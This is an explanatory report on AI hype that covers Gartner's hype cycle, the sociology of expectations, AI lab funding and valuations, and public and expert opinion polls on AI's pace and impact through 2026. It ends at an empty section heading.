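# AI hype, the money behind the labs, and what the public and experts believe

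## What is hype, and why do AI labs depend on expectations?

AI hype is claims and expectations about artificial intelligence that go beyond the evidence. AI labs, the companies that train leading AI models, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They spend heavily on computers and staff well before they can know what the resulting systems will earn. Google DeepMind's rich parent company pays its bills, but OpenAI and Anthropic have had to persuade outside investors repeatedly that the next system will be worth the cost. In November 2026 Anthropic listed its shares on the stock market, while OpenAI postponed its listing.

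Journalists, investors and online writers argue about whether the expectations behind this money are reasonable. Much of that argument is muddled because people use the word "hype" for quite different complaints.

### A false claim, a forecast and a price

A company that tells customers its tool can do a job today, when it can't, is making a false claim about a present product, and customers can check it by trying the tool. The research firm Gartner (2026) gave an example in June 2026 from the market for replacing mainframes, the large central computers that still run many old and critical business programs. Vendors offer generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) to translate these programs. Gartner's analyst Alessandro Galimberti warned that the tools fall further and further short of what the vendors' marketing promises, and he blamed investor pressure on vendors to put AI into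 everything. Gartner expects more than 70% of the mainframe projects begun in 2026 to miss their intended benefits, though this is a prediction from a firm that sells technology advice to businesses.

Forecasts are harder to fault because they can turn out wrong without having been dishonest, or even unreasonable, when they were made. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) collects several about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined future system able to do any intellectual task a person can. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in 2011 that there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in September 2024 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. The fair criticism of a forecaster is that they were more confident than the evidence justified, which is a matter of degree.

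Some prices make sense only if a forecast comes true. In October 2026 Gartner (2026) calculated that the owners of AI data centers would need $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030 to cover the capital spending they have announced, their financing costs and a 12% return. Expecting that much revenue could be too optimistic even if nobody has said anything untrue. Shareholders could also lose their money if AI does everything its makers predict but competition eliminates the profits. And an investment can be reasonable even if it will probably lose money, such as paying $1 for a one-in-ten chance of $20.

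A failed product demonstration is weak evidence that a company's shares are overpriced, and a high share price isn't evidence that anyone lied.

### Gartner's curve

Gartner has also published the best-known picture of hype, the hype cycle, since 1995. It is a line that rises steeply, collapses and then climbs gently until it levels off. The vertical axis shows expectations, and the horizontal axis relates them to proven value over time. Gartner's *2025年人工智能技术成熟度曲线* (2025), the Chinese-language edition of its AI report, defines the five stages. An Innovation Trigger, such as a breakthrough or a product launch, gets people talking. At the Peak of Inflated Expectations, more people use the technology, but there is still more hype than proof. In the Trough of Disillusionment, the excitement fades and early adopters report poor performance and low returns. On the Slope of Enlightenment, some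 of them see benefits and others work out how to adapt the technology to their own needs. On the Plateau of Productivity, the technology becomes ordinary. Gartner says the cycle often takes three to five years, though some technologies "fall off along the way".

Generative AI seemed at first to follow Gartner's hype cycle closely. It was at the top of the AI curve in 2023 and nearing the edge of the trough a year later, according to THE Journal's *Cloud AI Slides to Rock Bottom in Gartner 'Hype Cycle'* (2024). In August 2024, Gartner (2024) described it as "over the Peak of Inflated Expectations". BigDATAwire (2025) reported that it was in the trough by the summer of 2025.

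AI's position on Gartner's hype cycle in 2026 depends on the chart. In January, Gartner (2026) put AI as a whole in the trough "throughout 2026". The firm also publishes a separate curve for generative AI, which covers 30 technologies. Chi-gyu Hwang of the Korean outlet Digital Today, summarizing The Register's coverage, wrote that none of the 30 had reached the plateau but that applications such as coding assistants were already climbing the slope. In July, Gartner's *The 2026 Hype Cycle for GenAI* (2026) predicted that assistants like ChatGPT would soon reach the plateau. Gartner has another curve for AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. According to Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals*, interest in agents is rising fast, and so is confusion among businesses about what agents can already do.

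Gartner's January announcement put AI in the trough, but it also forecast that worldwide AI spending would rise 44% in 2026, to $2.52 trillion, with more than half going to infrastructure. Spending and expectations had also diverged in 2024, when 404 Media quoted Gartner's finding that AI investment had reached a new high while generative AI had mostly "yet to deliver its anticipated business value". A trough in Gartner's sense is a mood among business customers, which is different from an AI winter, a period in which funding itself dries up.

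The evidence suggests that most technologies don't follow the curve. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for the pattern in Gartner's own technology databases and found that the records did not fit the model well. The same year, the venture investor Michael Mullany went through Gartner's yearly charts of emerging technologies since 2000. He found that only a handful of more than 200 entries, including cloud computing and 3D printing, had followed the curve even roughly from start to finish. In August 2024, *The Economist* traced breakthrough technologies over time and estimated that perhaps a fifth go through the full sequence of excitement, despondency and wide adoption. It also estimated that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never come out.

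If most technologies in the trough stay there, as that last estimate suggests, a technology's place on the curve is no reason to expect it to recover. People often take comfort in the trough because the slope comes next, but that comfort has to come from facts about the particular technology. Gartner's own presenters are careful on this point, saying in *Understanding the Hype Cycle* that a technology "might actually reach" the plateau.

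Cloud AI services, which let customers rent AI over the internet, moved backwards on Gartner's curve, from the slope in 2023 to the trough in 2024. THE Journal reported that Gartner attributed this to a wave of new generative products with capacity, reliability and cost problems. Labels also change between charts. BigDATAwire's *AI Agents Debut Atop Gartner 2025 Hype Cycle for Emerging Tech* (2025) describes agents as new to the chart that year, but Gartner's 2024 announcement for the same chart lists "autonomous agents" and "multiagent systems". With changing labels and no unit on the vertical axis, it is hard to say what observation would count against the curve. It is probably best read as a summary of Gartner's conversations with customers, which has some value, rather than as a forecast.

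### How a promise becomes an obligation

Sociologists have a more useful account, which Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and Harro van Lente set out in 2006 in *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology*. Their central idea is that expectations about the future change what people do now, and so help determine what happens.

In the 1990s, van Lente worked out how promises about a technology become obligations. In rough outline, a research group or company promises that a technology will do something valuable, and the promise attracts money and staff that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Funders write it into their plans, rivals start their own programs to avoid falling behind, and the promise soon becomes a list of targets. By then the people who made it have taken the money, hired the staff and signed the contracts, so they have to deliver or explain themselves.

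AI labs depend on expectations because they must pay for chips, electricity and scarce researchers before they have a new model to sell. Microsoft announced a $10 billion partnership with OpenAI in January 2023, and in April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion more, then the largest private funding round on record, according to Belsunces Gonçalves. OpenAI could point to the work each sum funded when it asked for the next. If a lab stopped making promises, it would have trouble paying for the system that might have fulfilled them.

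Hype is therefore not necessarily false. Some claims go beyond the evidence when they are made but come true later, partly because people believed them enough to fund the work. In 2020 OpenAI researchers published results suggesting that language models improve steadily as they grow. Investors who funded much larger models on that basis were betting that the trend would continue, and ChatGPT's success made the bet look sound. But money cannot make every promise come true, and the sociology of expectations has no method for predicting which ones it will. Borup and colleagues noticed a pattern that helps a little. The people closest to the research tend to express more doubt than enthusiasts a step or two away, who see the results but not the failed attempts.

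### Promises that never fall due

Any obligation a promise creates is weaker when the promise has no clear date or content. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that AGI is this kind of promise and calls the result "deep hype". Ordinary hype about a product fades when the product disappoints. Deep hype can outlast any single letdown because it promises a transformation of civilization at some unspecified time, which nobody can check in the present.

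The argument depends on AGI being vague in several ways. Researchers disagree about what "general" means, what AGI would be for and when it might come. It is also unclear how AGI would make money. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed to define it by a financial threshold of at least $100 billion in profits. Its consequences are equally uncertain, from its effect on jobs to whether humans would survive it. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that promises of abundance and warnings of catastrophe both keep attention and money flowing to the same few companies.

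Parts of this are persuasive, since a vague goal does let a company change its plans without admitting defeat. But the paper assumes, without establishing it, that AGI is not feasible. It first calls the feasibility of AGI controversial and later calls AGI a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible". Someone who thinks AGI is likely within a decade will read the same facts as ordinary investment in a risky project. The paper's assumption has also become less plausible. By October 2026 Gartner (2026) was reporting that concern about generative AI had shifted from what the models can do to whether applications are reliable and pay for themselves. Some of the promises can also be checked, because they come with dates. Legg's is 2028, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said AGI will begin to happen in 2030.

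A single word can also be vague. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) examine terms that have a rich everyday meaning and a much narrower technical one. (Polysemy means that one word has several related meanings.) They coin "glosslighting" for using such a term so that the audience hears the everyday meaning, while the speaker can claim to have meant the technical one if anybody objects.

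"Reasoning" is their clearest case. In "chain-of-thought" prompting, a language model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. An influential paper on the technique left open whether the model was "actually 'reasoning'", but its title said that the technique "elicits reasoning". Later technical reports from the labs presented improved "reasoning capabilities" as a finding. To the public, "alignment" similarly suggests harmony between machines and human values, but in practice it often means training a model on a narrow stand-in for those values, such as people's ratings of its answers. LaCroix and colleagues also point out that John McCarthy picked the name "artificial intelligence" in 1955 to attract attention and money for a summer workshop.

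This ambiguity doesn't require a plan to deceive. LaCroix and colleagues call it strategic because its effects are foreseeable and institutions reward it, even where each researcher sincerely means the narrow sense of a term. Scientists often borrow words from ordinary speech, and physicists have done so with "force" and "work" without much harm.

AI differs because investors and lawmakers act on the everyday meaning of a word like "reasoning". Finding out how many of them the word misleads requires experiments rather than a philosophical analysis of usage.

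Critics can spread hype as well. The historian of technology Lee Vinsel called this "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*. A critic accepts a company's boast that its technology will change the world, but says the change will be bad. For example, a firm says its software can steer what people want, and the critic warns that it is doing so, though neither has checked whether it can. The warning makes the firm look powerful and the critic's subject more exciting.

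Vinsel's point is sound about evidence but weak about motives. Some alarming claims about AI are true, and a warning can be right even if it would also help sell the product. The remedy is to test the underlying claim about what the system does.

### How a lab raises money

Expectations turn into money through a few standard transactions, and headlines often blur them together.

A young company's shares belong at first to its founders and early employees. When the company needs cash, it holds a funding round, in which it creates new shares and sells them to a small group of investors. These may be large corporations, or they may be venture capital firms, which buy into many young companies in the hope that a few will succeed enormously. The company and the investors negotiate a price per share, and that price multiplied by the total number of shares is the valuation, or the price of the whole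 company.

Suppose a firm has 1,000 shares. It creates 100 more and sells them to one investor for $50 each. That price values all 1,100 shares at $55,000, although the investor paid only $5,000. A year later, an employee sells ten existing shares to an outsider for $80 each. This sale raises the firm's valuation by $33,000, to $88,000, although only $800 changes hands and none of it goes to the firm.

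Stock markets value large companies this way every day. But the valuation reflects what an eager buyer will pay for a small slice, and the owners could not all sell at that price at once. A small sale can also lower the valuation. If ten shares sold at $30, it would fall to $33,000. OpenAI raised $40 billion in 2025 at a valuation of $300 billion. If that figure includes the new money, as is usual, the buyers paid for a little over 13% of the company, and their price set the value of the rest.

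Another weakness of private valuations is that they usually count every share at the same price. Investors in a funding round commonly receive preferred shares, which entitle them to get their money back before ordinary shareholders if the company is sold for a low price. An employee's ordinary share is worth less because it lacks that protection.

The ten-share sale in the example is a small version of an employee share sale. Labs pay their staff partly in shares, which are hard to sell while the company is private, so labs sometimes arrange for outside investors to buy some of them. The cash goes to the employees, so a new valuation reached in such a sale doesn't show that the lab has more money to build with.

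An initial public offering, or IPO, is the first sale of a company's shares to the general public. In the United States, the company hires banks to find buyers and files a document called an S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal market regulator. The main part of the S-1 is the prospectus, which discloses the company's finances and risks. The regulator's staff review the disclosures and can demand changes, but they do not judge whether the shares are worth the price. Investors can sue over material false statements in a prospectus, so it tends to be worded much more cautiously than a chief executive's blog.

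The banks and the company then agree on an offer price, and the shares begin to trade on an exchange. From that day, the valuation moves as traders change their minds about what the company is worth. Usually only a minority of the shares is on the market at first, because founders, employees and early investors commonly agree not to sell for some months. If a company floats a tenth of its shares, the price people pay for them also determines the value of the other nine tenths.

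## What does the public think of AI and of the money going into it?

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and far more of them expect it to do harm than good. Pollsters have asked much less about the money going into it. The main exception is a February 2026 online poll by YouGov (2026), in which 54% of Americans said companies were investing too much in AI.

People can be against AI for quite different reasons. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) puts fears about jobs and electricity bills under the same headline as a complaint about the "AI hype cycle". An illustrator may dislike image generators because they are good, and a programmer who uses a chatbot all day may distrust the company that makes it. Others may doubt that AI can do what its makers advertise. Only this last attitude amounts to calling AI hype, and pollsters measure it least, so opposition to AI doesn't by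 itself show that the public has seen through the hype.

### The pace of AI

Two polls in 2026, one in February and one in September, found that nearly two-thirds of American adults think AI is developing too fast. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults from February 17 to 23 for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Sixty-three percent said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right, 2% said it was too slow, and 16% weren't sure. AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% held that view, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Another 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow, according to an Associated Press story by Ortutay and Sanders (2026).

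YouGov's polls for *The Economist* found slightly higher figures. In the May 9 to 11 poll, 71% said AI was moving too fast. Three weeks later, 65% said so when YouGov asked a similar question. The second poll sampled 1,604 adult citizens, according to *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It* (Weimer, 2026). The six-point gap could easily come from the change in wording and sampling error.

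The majority who say AI is moving "too fast" seem to believe its progress is real, since people who think AI is empty hype have little reason to want it slowed down. But "too fast" can also mean that companies are pushing half-finished tools on everyone, which is a complaint about quality. The poll in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* was especially open to that reading because it asked registered voters about the *use* of AI, which six in ten said was moving too quickly.

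Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked a better question. Interviewers phoned 1,397 adults from March 19 to 23 and asked whether AI development was moving faster than they had expected, about as fast, or not as fast. Fifty-one percent said faster, 38% said about as fast, and only 8% said not as fast. If many people felt let down by the labs' promises, that 8% ought to be much larger. But the answers depend on what people expected beforehand, and someone who had ignored the labs' forecasts may have expected very little. The public tends to predict slower progress than AI experts do, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

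### What people think AI can do

In 2026, Americans still rated AI below people on every task that Gallup had also asked about in 2023, according to *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), Gallup's joint project with Bentley University. But their opinion of AI's abilities has improved. The share who said AI was worse than people fell by seven points for driving a car, six for giving financial advice and five for medical advice. Most of those people moved to "about as well" rather than "better". The share who said AI was better rose only for helping students with homework, and only from 26% to 29%.

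In YouGov's late May poll, 43% said AI was currently worse than humans at thinking and reasoning in general, 21% said it was about the same and 17% said it was better. The published totals don't show how many of the 43% were also among the 65% who said AI was advancing too quickly, but the overlap must be between 8% and 43% of the sample. A comparison by party suggests that the two opinions have little to do with each other. Republicans split almost evenly on whether AI reasons worse than humans or at least as well, yet 66% of them said it was advancing too quickly.

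People who have doubts about AI today may still expect it to have large effects. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 adults between February 17 and March 20 about how AI would affect various parts of life over the next ten years. In the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 57% expected it to be good for medical research and discoveries, and 16% expected it to be bad. In the summer, the center asked about employment, and 12% expected AI to be good for it while 58% expected it to be bad. Few people would give either majority answer if they thought AI was useless.

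Fear of job losses is the clearest sign of public belief in AI. Gallup found that 79% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years. In Britain, King's College London surveyed 2,000 people aged 16 and over from April 16 to 22 for *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026). Nearly six in ten agreed with a bold forecast by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI lab Anthropic, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. Some may have agreed because they expect employers to replace people with AI whether or not it does the work well.

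YouGov ran a similar test with other well-known statements, without telling people who had made them. Sixty-five percent agreed with Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, that AI will open up ways of doing things nobody can imagine today. Fifty-four percent agreed with Sam Altman that it will change jobs as earlier technologies did. Only 22% agreed with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds a superintelligence; half disagreed. Americans seem to believe much of what the industry says about AI's power but to doubt that they will like the results.

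### Distrust of the companies

Distrust of AI companies is widespread and mostly concerns their conduct. In Pew's February survey, 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Gallup asked about businesses in general, most of which use AI but don't develop it, and 27% trusted them "a lot" or "some" to use it responsibly. In *National AI Toplines* (2025), a November poll of 2,257 likely voters by the advocacy group Demand Progress, 12% said they trusted the companies developing AI "to adequately prioritize safety" and 70% said they distrusted them.

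None of those questions is about whether the companies exaggerate what their products can do. The closest was Quinnipiac's question about whether businesses were doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI, to which 76% said no. A company can be secretive about where it uses AI and still be accurate about how well it works, so that answer doesn't show that people doubt the technology.

Opinions of individual companies vary a great deal. Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, asked 4,655 people about several of them on December 19 and 20, 2025, and Climate Power published the results in *America Is All In AI Data Centers Research* (2026). Google's ratings were 78% favorable and 19% unfavorable even though it owns one of the leading labs, so making AI evidently doesn't by itself make a company unpopular. OpenAI's ratings were 29% favorable and 36% unfavorable. Anthropic's were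 8% and 13%, and the other 79% hadn't heard enough about it to say.

In Pew's February survey, 44% of adults had used ChatGPT and 6% had used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Most Americans knew too little about Anthropic then to have a view on its finances, though the company is probably better known since its stock-market listing.

### How opinions have changed

Dislike, distrust and disbelief are separate attitudes, since they haven't risen and fallen together. The Annenberg survey is especially useful here because 1,241 of the 1,320 respondents in its second wave, from June 16 to July 19, had also answered the first.

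| Pollster | Answer | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) |
| Quinnipiac University | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) |
| Quinnipiac University | AI will mean fewer job opportunities | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) |
| Gallup | Trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly | 31% (2025) | 27% (2026) |
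| Pew Research Center | Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% (2024) | 59% (February 2026) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | AI's impact on the US will be negative | 42% (February–March 2026) | 39% (June–July 2026) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Oppose new data centers in their area | 49% (February–March 2026) | 61% (June–July 2026) |

In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of people expecting harm from AI in their daily lives grew by 11 points in less than a year, even as the share using AI to research topics rose from 37% to 51%. Trust in the information AI produces barely changed over the same months, so the polls show no sign that people had come to think it worked worse.

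Pew's overall figure stayed at 59% because opposite changes among Republicans and Democrats cancelled out. Lack of confidence in the companies fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats. Party loyalty is a more likely cause than any product or share price, since both parties' supporters were looking at the same companies.

Gallup's rise is smaller when measured from 2023, when 40% already said that AI did more harm than good. The main change is among people aged 18 to 29, 27% of whom held that view in 2024 and 47% of whom do now. In YouGov's polling, by contrast, negative views rose from 34% to just over 50% in three years, according to Axios. The polls suggest that dislike has grown since 2025, but they differ on whether it is much higher than in 2023.

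Annenberg's respondents hardly changed their minds about AI's overall effect on the country, since a difference of two or three points is well within the margin of error. But opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points in four months. When Quinnipiac asked opponents for their reasons, 72% named electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. Most people come into contact with the labs' capital spending through data centers, and they are bothered by the effect on their neighborhood. They can object to higher power bills without having an opinion on whether the investment will pay off.

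### Other countries

The research company Ipsos runs the largest regular comparison between countries, the AI Monitor. Its 2025 edition covered 23,216 adults in 30 countries between March 21 and April 4. Stanford HAI reports that 59% of them said products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, up from 52% in 2022. Over the same period, the share who said such products made them nervous rose from 39% to 52%. The list of countries also changed, so the exact size of either rise is uncertain, but people can clearly become more hopeful and more nervous at once.

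More than 80% of people in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expected AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years, and in those countries excitement was more common than nervousness. Ipsos' *The British reserve*, which draws on a later 32-country edition, reports that 62% of Britons were nervous about AI products, against an average of 50%, and only 29% were excited. Yet most Britons also believed Amodei's forecast about jobs. Expecting AI to be powerful evidently goes with excitement in some countries and nervousness in others.

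Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) ranks AI among the least trusted industries the firm tracks in the United States, and describes the distrust as almost entirely confined to rich English-speaking countries. Sampling may explain some of that contrast. Online surveys in poorer countries mainly reach people who are younger, more educated and more urban than the general population, a problem Stanford HAI warns of in a separate survey of 47 countries. Ipsos's surveys have the same problem, which probably makes countries such as Indonesia and India look more enthusiastic about AI than they are.

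### How wording and samples change the answers

Russell, Smith and Cousens (2025) reported in *Views of AI and data centers* in December 2025 that 49% of Americans had a favorable view of AI. Less than three months later, an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters found 26% favorable and 46% negative, according to The Washington Times (2026). Opinion is very unlikely to have fallen that far so quickly. NBC's figures leave 28% of voters on neither side, whereas Russell and colleagues had only about 11% of women on neither side (they gave no such split for men). If NBC's question offered a neutral option, that would explain much of the gap, because people with weak opinions choose the middle answer when there is one.

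The answer options also affect poll results on harm. Gallup let people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did. Quinnipiac made respondents choose between the two, and 55% chose harm. Someone could accurately quote Quinnipiac's 55% to show that the public has turned against AI, or Gallup's 39% to play that down.

The share of people who say they trust AI's accuracy also depends on the answer choices. In late March Quinnipiac asked how much of the time people could trust information generated by AI, and 21% said most or almost all of the time. About a week later YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens how much they trusted AI to provide accurate information, and 47% said a great deal or a fair amount. A person who thinks a chatbot is usually right but checks anything important could honestly answer either question either way.

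Some poll questions steer respondents more strongly toward one answer. Gizmodo quoted a Blue Rose Research question that offered a choice between help for workers who lose their jobs to AI and incentives for tech companies to keep innovating. The question mentioned a downside only for the incentives, in an "even if" clause. Statements that people can only accept or reject skew answers less, but they still do so because many respondents tend to agree with whatever they read. In an Ipsos poll from March 2026, which Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) summarizes, 66% agreed that AI development needs to slow down and 76% agreed that people need to keep up with it. The majorities that agreed with Pichai's and Altman's statements are probably inflated for the same reason.

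How a pollster finds its respondents also matters. Pew, Annenberg and AP-NORC recruit their panels at random, and Quinnipiac dials random phone numbers, so nearly every adult has some chance of being in the sample. YouGov uses an opt-in panel, which people sign up for themselves and get paid to answer. It then gives extra weight to groups that are too small in its sample. Weighting can correct for having too few older people, but it can't fully correct for whatever makes people join an online panel, which likely includes comfort with technology.

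This makes little difference on the question of pace, where YouGov's 65% is almost the same as Pew's 63%. But the results by age conflict. YouGov found that 32% of adults under 30 would support a data center nearby, compared with 22% of older adults. In Annenberg's summer survey, the youngest adults were the least willing, at 8%, compared with 17% of those over 65. Annenberg surveyed only 213 people under 30, so its figure for them is imprecise, but Pew and Gallup also found young people more negative about AI generally. Survey researchers have found opt-in panels least reliable for young adults, partly because some respondents click answers at random to get paid, so the random samples are a better guide to age differences.

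### What nobody has asked about the money

YouGov's poll of February 13 to 16 comes closest to measuring what the public thinks of AI spending. In it, 54% thought companies were investing too much in AI, 22% said the right amount, 4% said too little, and about a fifth gave no view. Respondents who said "too much" could have meant that investors will lose their money, or that the money will succeed in doing something they don't want. In the same poll, 63% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Not all of the 54% believe in a bubble, and there's no way to tell how many do.

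Other polls that come close have the same weakness. Talker Research found that 54% of 2,000 American adults were "getting tired of hearing" about AI, but more respondents saw AI positively (40%) than negatively (30%). People can be tired of a subject and still think it matters. Public Citizen's memo also cites a February poll by the progressive firm Data for Progress in which 46% of voters thought AI was likely to hurt the economy, nine points more than in December. Those voters may fear unemployment, a stock-market crash or both.

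There is somewhat more evidence about people who own shares. *The Motley Fool's 2026 AI Survey* (Cable, 2026) reported that nine in ten individual investors in AI planned to hold or buy more AI stocks over the next year. About 60% of all respondents were confident of strong long-term returns. The Motley Fool sells investment advice, and people who already own a stock are unlikely to call it overpriced, so the results are little guide to what everyone else thinks. Professional fund managers are asked directly about a bubble, but they are a tiny and unusual group.

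The main US polls of 2026, from Pew, Quinnipiac, Annenberg, Gallup and AP-NORC, reported no questions about whether AI companies are overvalued, whether there is an AI bubble, or OpenAI's or Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public. AP-NORC finished its interviews on September 28, weeks before Anthropic's listing, so its poll can't show any reaction to the listing.

As a result, people can make claims that the polls can't support. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported Quinnipiac's results and noted that worries were worsening as four big companies planned to spend $650 billion. Both statements are true, but Quinnipiac hadn't asked about the spending. To find out whether financial news changes people's opinions, a pollster would have to question the same people before and after a big announcement, as Annenberg did between spring and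 summer. It would also have to ask separately whether AI shares are worth their price and whether AI is good for the country.

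## Do AI experts think the technology is overhyped, and have they been right?

AI researchers often complain that people overestimate what AI can do. But when they make forecasts with numbers and dates, they usually predict faster progress than the public does, and since late 2024 most have still underestimated it. The heads of AI companies have more often made the opposite mistake, promising advances sooner than they arrived.

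### The AAAI survey

The best-known evidence that experts think AI is overhyped comes from a March 2025 report on the future of the field by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society for AI researchers (AAAI, 2025). The society surveyed 475 people for the report. Two-thirds worked mainly in universities, 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students.

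Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, and only 36% of them, about 170 people, picked *AI Perception vs. Reality*, a chapter chaired by the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks. Of those, 79% disagreed that the current perception of AI's capabilities matches reality. When AAAI asked how the mismatch was hindering research, 74% said hype drives the field's directions, 12% said theoretical work suffers, and 4% said fewer students are interested in academic research.

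Researchers who are fed up with hype have more reason to answer questions about it, and the chapter warns of this bias. If everyone who skipped the topic thought perceptions of AI were accurate, the share who saw a mismatch would be only 28%. The true share is surely higher, but the survey doesn't show that 79% of AI researchers think AI is overhyped.

The wording of the questions is also a problem. Someone who thought the public *underrated* AI would also have disagreed that perception matches reality. Brooks's chapter takes the answers to mean that perceptions are overblown, which is probably right for most of them, since the chapter is about how to challenge exaggerated claims. The question about how the mismatch hinders research also assumed that it does.

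In the same survey, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. A researcher could doubt current approaches and still expect somebody to find one that would work within five years. The respondents weren't dismissing AI either, since 82% wanted public control of any AGI that private companies develop.

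Among those who answered AAAI's questions on reasoning, 62% also thought human-level reasoning would require AI to be at least half "symbolic", or based on explicit rules and logic instead of patterns learned from data. Language models have since gone much further in mathematics than that answer would suggest.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict things, has run a better survey since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the 339 experts on the panel, known as LEAP, who include highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at the leading labs and policy specialists. The institute puts the same questions to members of the public and to "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in past forecasting contests. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes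 on each survey and explained their reasoning. Most questions have numbers and dates, so others can check the answers later.

In the first surveys, the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, up from about 4% in November 2024. The median expert also expected it to use 7% of US electricity and score 75% on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a mathematics PhD student several days. The median expert saw a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. Experts disagreed widely about this last forecast, with a quarter putting the chance above 81% and another quarter putting it below 30%.

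The public expected less progress than the experts did, with median forecasts for 2030 of 50% on FrontierMath and 10% of working hours. Experts gave a 32% chance that AI would matter at least as much as the printing press or the Industrial Revolution, while the public gave 22%. The two groups' forecasts overlap heavily, though. In a random pair of one expert and one member of the public, the expert predicts faster progress only 16% more often than chance.

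Experts also expected much less progress than the heads of the labs, who were predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. Murphy and colleagues described three scenarios for 2030. The average expert assigned 23% to the "rapid" scenario, which resembles the lab leaders' claims, and 28% to the "slow" one, in which progress nearly stops.

The institute asked panelists what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, so these two figures are not the probabilities that panelists gave the scenarios. An expert who was sure that progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of their colleagues to call it rapid, would have answered about 25% for "rapid" while thinking it had no chance. The Forecasting Research Institute first presented the answers as probabilities in its report, then revised the report after readers objected, according to the comments on its *Introducing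 LEAP*.

By spring 2026, experts expected AI to matter more than they had nine months earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports panelists' ratings of AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25, so the gap between experts and the public widened.

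The panel still expects AGI much later than the labs do. The median expert gives an 80% chance that it will exist before 2100 and, if it does, expects it around 2050. The definition is demanding, because the system must outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

### How AI can be both oversold and underestimated

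An expert can agree with both surveys, even though they seem to contradict each other. Lab leaders expect the fastest progress, most experts expect slower progress, and the public expects the slowest, so an expert in the middle can think both that the labs exaggerate and that the public expects too little.

The surveys also cover different periods. AAAI's questions were about AI as it was in early 2025, while LEAP's are mainly about 2030 and 2040. A person may trust a chatbot's legal advice too much today and still, if the experts are right, underestimate how much of a lawyer's work AI will do in ten years.

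AI experts were much more optimistic than the public about AI's effects in 2024. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compared Pew Research Center's 2024 surveys of 1,013 AI experts and 5,410 American adults. According to eWeek, 47% of the experts were more excited than concerned about AI's growing use in daily life, compared with 11% of the public, while 15% of the experts and 51% of the public were more concerned than excited. Both groups wanted more control over how AI affects their own lives. *AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* (2025) adds that 56% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 17% of the public.

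Pew's questions were about whether people welcome AI, not how powerful they expect it to be. The gap between experts and the public therefore doesn't prove that experts believe the hype, though people sometimes cite it as proof. Experts also have careers in AI, which gives them a motive to think well of it.

The size of the gap depends on which members of the public are surveyed. When LEAP asked about AI's effect on the country over the same 20 years, 57.5% of its experts were positive, almost the same as Pew's 56%. But 42% of its public panel were also positive, more than twice Pew's share. Part of that difference may be a real change since 2024, though the polls in the previous section show no sign of one. A more likely explanation is that people who agree to fill in long forecasting surveys are unusually interested in technology.

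### The main positions

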